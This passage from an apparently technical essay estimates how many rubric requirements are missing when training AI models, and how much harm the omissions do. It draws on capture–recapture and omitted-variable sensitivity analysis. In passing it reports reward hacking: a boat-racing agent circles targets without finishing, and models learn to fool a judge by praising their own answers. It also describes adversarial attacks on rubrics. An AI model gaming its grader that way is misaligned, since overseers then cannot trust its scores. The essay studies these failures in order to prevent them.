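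These percentages are errors in the estimated total, and the percentage error in the number missing can be much larger. If there are 40 requirements and two reviewers together find 20, an estimate 36% below the true total is about 26. The designer would then expect 6 missing requirements when there are 20.

Correcting for past errors doesn't solve this. Briand and colleagues scaled up each estimate according to the typical error on the other documents. With two inspectors, this multiplied the variance of the jackknife estimates by 3.7. Estimates that had been severely low were still too low, and those with little or no underestimation became too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a filter based on experience, though their inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes.

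Estimates can also be too high. In a later experiment on code, a standard method consistently overestimated the number of defects, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly all of them. A designer is unlikely to have found nearly all the requirements for a general-purpose assistant.

### Why the count is usually too low

Underestimates are common because some requirements are harder for everyone to think of. Suppose there are 60 requirements, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any given obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, each finds 20 and they share 13.2, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30. They would conclude that three or four requirements are missing when the real number is about 33.

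The reviewers' lists overlap mostly on obvious requirements, which makes their search look more thorough than it is. If both reviewers find any given requirement with the same probability, the expected result is roughly

estimated total = true total / (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by their mean. Any variation in difficulty lowers the estimate.

Asking the same language model twice makes this worse, since both lists reflect the same training. In *RubricBench*, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at choosing between answers fell from 48.0% to 46.8% with 32 sampled rubrics per task instead of 4, while human rubrics raised it to 73.4%. Showing a model rubrics for similar questions doesn't reliably help either. In *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), doing so failed to bring the model's own rubrics closer to human ones in two of five settings.

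The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Using two different models would therefore reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, but both models could still miss the same requirements. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models interview a simulated client who wanted a website and had requirements that the initial request left out. The best model uncovered 32% of them. Almost all the models uncovered close to none of the requirements about visual style, although they did moderately well on content and interaction.

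If two such models each found 18 of 30 content requirements, with an average of 10.8 in common, capture–recapture would correctly estimate 30 content requirements. The estimate would still be 30 however many style requirements the client also had, because neither model ever finds any of those.

Hidden requirements can expose this kind of blind spot if the designer includes several of each kind. In the first example, suppose 14 of the 20 hidden requirements concern medical content and 6 concern style. The reviewers rediscover 13 of the content requirements and 2 of the style requirements, and their 30 other proposals are split evenly between the two kinds. Estimating each kind separately gives about 16 other content requirements and 45 other style requirements. Subtracting the 30 that the reviewers proposed leaves about 31 missing, compared with 10 when both kinds are estimated together. With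 only 6 hidden style requirements, the style estimate is very uncertain, and if the reviewers had rediscovered none of them, the formula would divide by zero. Even then, the designer would know to look for more style requirements.

### Why requirements go unstated

How closely the withheld requirements resemble the unknown ones depends on why nobody wrote the unknown ones down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares gaps in AI objectives with gaps in contracts, which economists and legal scholars have studied for decades.

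Some contracts omit terms because drafting them does not seem worth the effort. A designer who stops working on a rubric after an afternoon leaves the same kind of gap. The designer would probably have found the missing requirements with more time, so other reviewers should find many of them, and they should be similar to the known requirements withheld for the test.

Other gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but it circled and hit targets without finishing. Reviewers who imagine only a normal race would all miss this problem, and withholding requirements about normal racing would not reveal it.

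People also leave out what they take for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, with no term stating that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas. Any reviewer would agree to that term, but few would think to list it. The best requirements to withhold as stand-ins for such omissions are those the designer almost didn't bother to record.

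A requirement may also be hard to describe or check. Spangher and colleagues studied about 1,200 concepts by having one model label texts according to a concept and another work out the instruction from the labels. They predict that even much more capable models will fail at this task for some concepts, such as "comic voice", but people agree at least moderately well on 76% of these concepts. A designer may want an answer to have the right voice, but they have to put a requirement into words before hiding it, so no hidden requirement can represent this well.

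Finally, designers sometimes postpone a decision until they know more, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. A count made today can't include preferences that designers will form only after seeing how people use the system.

### A list that changes during training

Capture–recapture assumes that nothing enters or leaves the population during the count. This is reasonable when inspectors all read the same document, but less so for a model in training, because its behavior keeps giving designers new things to object to.

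*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria to a rubric throughout training. At each step, it pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. A second language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into criteria and merges duplicates. Eight pairs typically produced about eight new criteria per prompt, although the human-written rubrics already averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones.

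The added criteria seem useful. A small model trained on the human rubrics alone had a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.0% when OnlineRubrics added criteria. Its score on separate human-written rubrics for general prompts rose from 61.0 to 63.2, so training on the new criteria also helped with requirements that people had written independently.

Some of these criteria address behavior that training produced. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that fooled the judge by learning to praise their own answers as the most relevant. Hardly anyone would have listed a requirement against this before a model did it, although designers presumably never wanted it and the requirement arguably existed all along. Reviewers who saw only the original model's answers would have had no reason to list it. A count of missing requirements therefore applies to a particular model at a particular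 stage of training.

Requirements can also be removed from the list. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) recommend excluding basic criteria that every existing model meets, and try to add ones that will catch the flaws of stronger models. A list may therefore get shorter only because models have improved. It also can no longer be used to detect whether a later model stops meeting an excluded requirement.

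*RubricArmor*, a method from Yang and colleagues for repairing rubrics, attacks them to find gaps before training begins. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge must confirm that a flaw is serious before the rubric is changed.

Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and successful attacks then became rarer. This could mean that few gaps remained, or that the attacker could not find the remaining ones. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, so any blind spot it had would probably have affected all three steps.

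### Splitting and merging requirements

On one benchmark, the repairs in *RubricArmor* raised accuracy in choosing the better of two answers from 62.1% to 73.6%, while the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. The attacks mostly led to better wording of existing criteria, so a designer who measured completeness by counting criteria would have missed nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

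Any count depends on how finely the designer divides requirements. In *RubricBench*, the average number of criteria for the same tasks ranged from 4.4 to 15.4 across the automated methods. In the two-reviewer example, 12 requirements were on both lists, 12 only on the first and 8 only on the second.

| How the designer divides the requirements | Found | Estimated missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
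| Original lists | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Split every requirement in two | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Split only the shared ones | 44 | 4 | 8% |
| Split only the unshared ones | 52 | 32 | 38% |

Splitting every requirement in two doubles the number missing but leaves the share missing unchanged, so the share is the better figure to report. Uneven splitting changes both, and could easily happen if the designer divides familiar topics more finely than unfamiliar ones.

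Matching has a similar effect. If the designer misses four of the 12 matches because the reviewers worded them differently, the estimate triples from 8 to 24. Briand and colleagues had two people merge duplicate defects before counting. For rubrics, *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) instructs a model to compare the underlying concerns and ignore differences in wording or level of detail. *RubricRAG* (2026) counts a criterion as missed if no generated criterion is similar enough, so its result depends on the similarity threshold the researchers chose. Whoever merges and splits the requirements should do so without knowing which reviewer proposed each one, and before anyone calculates an estimate.

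For training, the total weight of the missing criteria may be more useful to know than their number. Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on how far missing criteria can distort a training step, and it depends on their total weight. Splitting a missing criterion with a weight of 10 into two with weights of 5 adds one to the count but doesn't change the limit.

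## Estimating how much the missing requirements matter

Counting the missing requirements doesn't show how much harm they do, since a designer could be missing thirty trivial requirements or a single one that keeps patients alive. To a first approximation, training on an incomplete objective costs the designer

loss ≈ sum over unknown requirements of (weight × fall).

A requirement's weight is the value the designer loses when its score drops by one point. Its fall is the number of points the score drops during training, which is the withheld-score change with the sign reversed. If training improves an unknown requirement, its fall is negative and the total loss shrinks.

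The approximation keeps the weights constant and adds together the loss from each missing requirement. This is exact for the four-attribute recommender, whose utility is a simple sum, but it can fail badly when requirements interact. For example, a medical answer that recommends a lethal dose is worthless even if it explains everything else clearly.

The same sum also equals

number missing × (average weight × average fall + covariance of weight and fall).

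Withheld requirements provide evidence about how far the missing requirements fall on average, and counting methods give a rough idea of how many are missing. Neither gives their weights, because designers can't say how much they would mind losing something they have never thought of. The covariance between weight and fall is also unknown, though it is positive when the most important requirements fall furthest.

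Suppose ten requirements are missing, with an average weight of 0.5 and an average fall of 6 points. If weight and fall are unrelated, the loss is 30. If five have a weight of 0.9 and fall by 10 points, and the other five have a weight of 0.1 and fall by 2, the averages are the same but the loss is 46. If the five with the higher weight fall by 2 points and the others by 10, the loss is 14.

### Omitted variables in statistics

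Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate a treatment's effect without a randomized experiment. A confounder is a factor associated with both the treatment and the outcome, and leaving one out biases the estimate. In a linear regression, the omitted-variable bias is

bias = impact × imbalance.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) illustrates this with a survey from Darfur. People who were physically harmed in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes than comparable people who were not. But perhaps people in the village center were more exposed to the attacks and also held different views. The imbalance is how much more likely harmed people were to live in the center, and the impact is how much attitudes differ between the center and the outskirts. If the imbalance is 0.25 and the impact is 0.2, the bias is 0.05,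 about half the estimated effect. With the same imbalance, an impact of 0.39 would account for all of it.

For a designer, a hidden confounder's impact corresponds to a missing requirement's weight, and its imbalance corresponds to the requirement's fall. But the researchers in Darfur measured the whole outcome, so a hidden confounder can explain at most the variation in attitudes that the measured factors leave unexplained. A designer who scores only known requirements has no such limit on the weights of the unknown ones. Users' overall ratings of the answers could provide a limit, but only for qualities that users notice.

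### Benchmarks from measured variables

To judge how large the bias might be, researchers can drop a measured variable and see how far the estimate moves. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010) call this benchmarking in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*. They studied 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart to monitor blood pressure. After adjusting for 19 background variables, they estimated that the catheter increased the logarithm of the length of stay by 0.112, which means stays were about 12% longer.

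| Variable dropped | Estimated effect | Association with treatment (t-statistic) | Share of unexplained variation in stay, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | | |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | 0.143 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Blood oxygen measure | 0.122 | 15.3 | 0.07 |
| Upper digestive bleeding | 0.112 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The oxygen measure has by far the strongest association with treatment of the three, but dropping it barely changes the estimate because it poorly predicts how long patients stay. Hosman and colleagues note that a hidden variable with the same association could do much more damage if it predicted the outcome better. In the extreme case, the bias would be 15.3 standard errors, or about 0.4, more than three times the estimated effect. Similarly, a large fall on a withheld requirement may do little harm itself, but it may be a sign that a more important requirement would fall just as far.

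Cinelli and Hazlett express the comparison as a relative strength, k:

k = variation that the hidden confounder explains / variation that the measured benchmark explains.

The treatment and the outcome each have their own k. In Darfur the benchmark is gender, which was probably the main influence on who was attacked within a village, because the militia targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden confounder as strong as gender in both respects would reduce the estimated effect to 77% of its original size. One twice as strong would reduce it to 55%, and one three times as strong to 32%. The regression can't show whether Darfur had a confounder three times as strong as gender.

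Another measure, the robustness value, is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to eliminate the effect. In the Darfur study, it is 13.9%.

### Why an identical variable can mislead

Informal benchmarking can give the wrong answer even when a hidden variable is exactly like a measured one. The method estimates how strongly the measured variable relates to the treatment and the outcome, then assumes that the hidden one relates to them equally strongly. Cinelli and Hazlett's *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking* simulates a treatment with no effect, where a measured factor and a hidden one influence the treatment and outcome in exactly the same way. Without the hidden factor, the regression gives an effect of 0.5. The informal benchmark implies that including a factor just like the measured one would lower this only to 0.31,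 although the correct answer is zero.

One error comes from measuring the two factors against different baselines. The measured factor explains a third of the variation in treatment, but the hidden factor explains half of what remains after the regression accounts for the measured one. The other error comes from controlling for the treatment. Because the treatment depends on both factors, controlling for it makes them look related when they aren't. As a result, the measured factor seems to explain 10% of the remaining variation in the outcome, while the hidden one explains 33%. The formal bounds in *Making sense of sensitivity* correct both errors and give zero.

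Withholding also measures a different model from the one the designer plans to use. It shows how far a withheld medical requirement falls in a model trained on eight requirements, but the designer needs to know how far the unknown requirements fall in the model trained on all ten. Adding the two withheld requirements to the objective may make the unknown ones fall further, or it may protect them. A formal correction would need a model of how requirements compete, which the regression formulas don't provide.

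Later work has extended formal benchmarking to other kinds of study. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) repeats the test with identical variables in a different model and finds that informal benchmarks drastically understate one of its two sensitivity parameters, while the formal procedure recovers both. Strezhnev's *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) shows that a benchmark can also make a result look too fragile. It reanalyzes a study of how a county's exposure to rising seas affects residents' support for climate measures. Exposure varies only between counties, but the original analysis measured confounders against variation among individuals. Correcting the mismatch raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. Withholding a requirement changes a whole training run, so a designer could make a similar mistake by comparing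 the fall in score with the spread of scores across prompts.

Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, break the bias down further. In their example, states that raised the minimum wage in 2007 saw teenage employment fall by an estimated 2.77%, or 3.66% after adjustment for differences between counties. The difference between the estimates is

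0.0089 = 0.194 × 0.117 × 2.548 × 0.154.

The 2.548 measures how much the counties differed, and the 0.117 measures how well those differences predicted employment trends. The 0.194 is the alignment, which is the correlation between the two effects, and the last number sets the scale. The counties differed greatly, but this hardly biased the estimate because the differences predicted little and alignment was low. A hidden confounder with perfect alignment and the same values for the other three factors would produce a bias of 0.046, enough to cancel the whole estimated effect. Alignment has much the same role as the covariance of weight and fall, and a designer can't observe either one for things nobody has measured.

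These researchers don't present benchmarking as proof that nothing important is missing. Wang and colleagues write that balance on measured variables cannot rule out unmeasured confounders. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (Huang and McCartan, 2026) both state that researchers can't test the assumption that they have measured every confounder. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), benchmarks imply no particular bound on the real confounder unless researchers make a "strong exchangeability-type assumption".

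Formal bounds also require a judgment about the part of the hidden confounder that measured variables don't explain, because they compare a benchmark with only that part. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) describes how hard this judgment is. A designer would likewise have to judge the part of an unknown requirement that the known ones don't cover.

### What exchangeability requires

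The estimate assumes that the withheld and unknown requirements are exchangeable. This means that, given the combined pool of requirements and the weight and fall of each, every division of the pool into withheld and unknown groups of these sizes was equally likely. Under this assumption, the average loss on the withheld requirements is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the unknown ones.

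Withholding requirements at random makes them comparable to the rest of the designer's list, but not necessarily to the requirements missing from it, because chance didn't decide which requirements got onto the list. Economists have made a similar assumption about measured and unmeasured variables. *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, a study of Catholic schools, treats the measured variables as a random subset of a large number of factors that affect both school choice and results. Its argument also requires that no single factor dominates. *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (Oster, 2019) makes the related point that an estimate's stability as researchers add variables is informative only if the measured variables are a guide to the unmeasured ones.

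Designers probably list the important and easily checked requirements first, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the withheld requirements have an average weight of 0.8 and their scores fall by 5 points, for a weighted loss of 4 each. If scores on the unknown requirements fall equally far but the average weight is only 0.4, the loss is 2 each, and the estimate is twice the true value. But training may also more easily damage requirements that are hard to check. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, scores rose on things to include but not on things to avoid. If scores on the unknown requirements fall by 20 points, still with a weight of 0.4, the loss is 8 each, and the estimate is half the true value.

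*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) provides some evidence about the weights. In three studies, people facing important decisions left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant to them, and they considered the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The paper reports the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm. This counts against the idea that people list everything important first, and so supports exchangeability of the weights. But the participants recognized the omitted objectives once they came up, and some unknown requirements may be much harder to recognize. The studies also provide no evidence about which objectives an optimizer would damage.

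A designer can partly test the exchangeability assumption by recording the order in which requirements were added to the list. If scores drop much more on the last ten requirements than on the first ten when each is withheld, they may drop even more on requirements not yet listed. A better but slower test is to save copies of the model from before and after training, keep looking for requirements, and later score both copies on the new ones. An average drop of 15 points on the new requirements, compared with 5 on the withheld ones, would be strong evidence against exchangeability.

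The new requirements should come from people who haven't seen the trained model's answers, because complaints about those answers will mostly be about things that got worse. Even if the two averages match, the requirements still undiscovered could be different.

### When none of twenty requirements falls

Suppose exchangeability does hold, and a designer withholds 20 requirements and finds that none of them falls by more than five points. If a share p of a large pool would fall that far, the chance of seeing no such fall among 20 random draws is (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

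p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

At 95% confidence, up to about 14% of the pool could still get worse. If 40 requirements are unknown, that is five or six of them. Reducing the bound to 5% would take 59 withheld requirements without a fall, and reducing it to 1% would take 299. A single fall among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent and that the judge notices every fall. If the 20 withheld requirements provide only as much information as ten independent ones, as the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues suggests is possible, the bound rises to 26%. If the results are independent but the judge misses half of the falls, the bound rises to 28%.

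### One omission that outweighs the rest

The 14% bound treats a fall in tidy formatting the same as a fall in safe dosing. Averaging the losses takes weights into account, but the average can be badly wrong if a few requirements account for most of the damage.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 requirements, omitting each of 99 would lose 1 unit of value, and omitting the remaining one would lose 1,000. That requirement might concern a rare case, such as never telling a patient to stop a certain drug abruptly. The designer knows and withholds 20 of the 100, selected at random.

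| | Average loss on the 20 withheld | Predicted loss on the other 80 | Actual loss on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy requirement is unknown (80% chance) | 1 | 80 | 1,079 |
| Heavy requirement is withheld (20% chance) | 50.95 | 4,076 | 80 |

The estimate is unbiased, because the predicted and actual losses have the same average over many repetitions. But in any one experiment it is wrong by a factor of at least 13. When the designer misses the heavy requirement, all 20 withheld losses are identical, so the usual standard error is zero even though the estimate is far off.

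A requirement's effect is also hard to measure when the requirement rarely applies. If the drug comes up in one medical question in 5,000, a test set of 1,000 questions has about an 82% chance of not including it, so even a designer who knew to withhold this requirement could easily record no fall.

### A stress test in place of an estimate

Without exchangeability, a designer can still ask how damaging the unknown requirements would have to be to reverse a conclusion. If the designer wants to know whether training was worthwhile, the break-even point is

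k = net gain on all known requirements / loss on the worst withheld requirement.

Suppose training produces a net gain of 12 units after subtracting the losses on the withheld requirements. The worst withheld requirement has a weight of 0.8 and falls by 5 points, a loss of 4 units, so k is 12 / 4 = 3. The training was worthwhile unless the unknown requirements together lost more than three times as much as the worst withheld one. A single omission could lose that much, but so could eleven omissions that each lose 30% as much as the worst withheld requirement, so the designer still needs to estimate how many omissions there might be.

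*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) defines a similar figure for survey research, the minimum relative confounding strength, which is how strong a hidden confounder must be, compared with a measured one, to overturn a result. A value above 1 means the hidden confounder would have to be stronger than the measured one, which is reassuring if the measured one is already among the strongest.

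It would be a mistake to treat the worst withheld loss as a ceiling. If n withheld and M unknown requirements are exchangeable, the chance that the worst of them all is an unknown one is M / (M + n), ignoring ties. With 20 of each, that is 50%. How much larger the unknown loss might be depends on how quickly large losses become rare. If they follow a power law, in which losses at least k times as large are k^α times rarer, the chance that some unknown requirement loses more than k times as much as the worst withheld one is roughly

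M / (M + n × k^α).

With 20 of each and α equal to 2, the chance is 10% when k is 3 and 5% when k is about 4.4. With α equal to 1, the chance is 25% when k is 3 and doesn't fall to 5% until k reaches 19. Twenty withheld losses are too few to estimate α precisely, so a designer should be wary of calling any particular k safe. Cinelli and Hazlett likewise refuse to set a universal threshold for their robustness value, because the same value can be reassuring in a well-understood study and worthless in a poorly controlled one.

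They also warn that weak benchmarks make results look better. In the medical example, if the designer had withheld only minor requirements and the worst of them had lost 0.4 units, the same net gain of 12 would have given a k of 30. Random selection is right for estimating an average, but a stress test should also include requirements that the designer expects to be important and easy for training to damage. For a medical model, the designer could, for example, withhold the warning signs of an emergency, but only in a copy that no patient will use.
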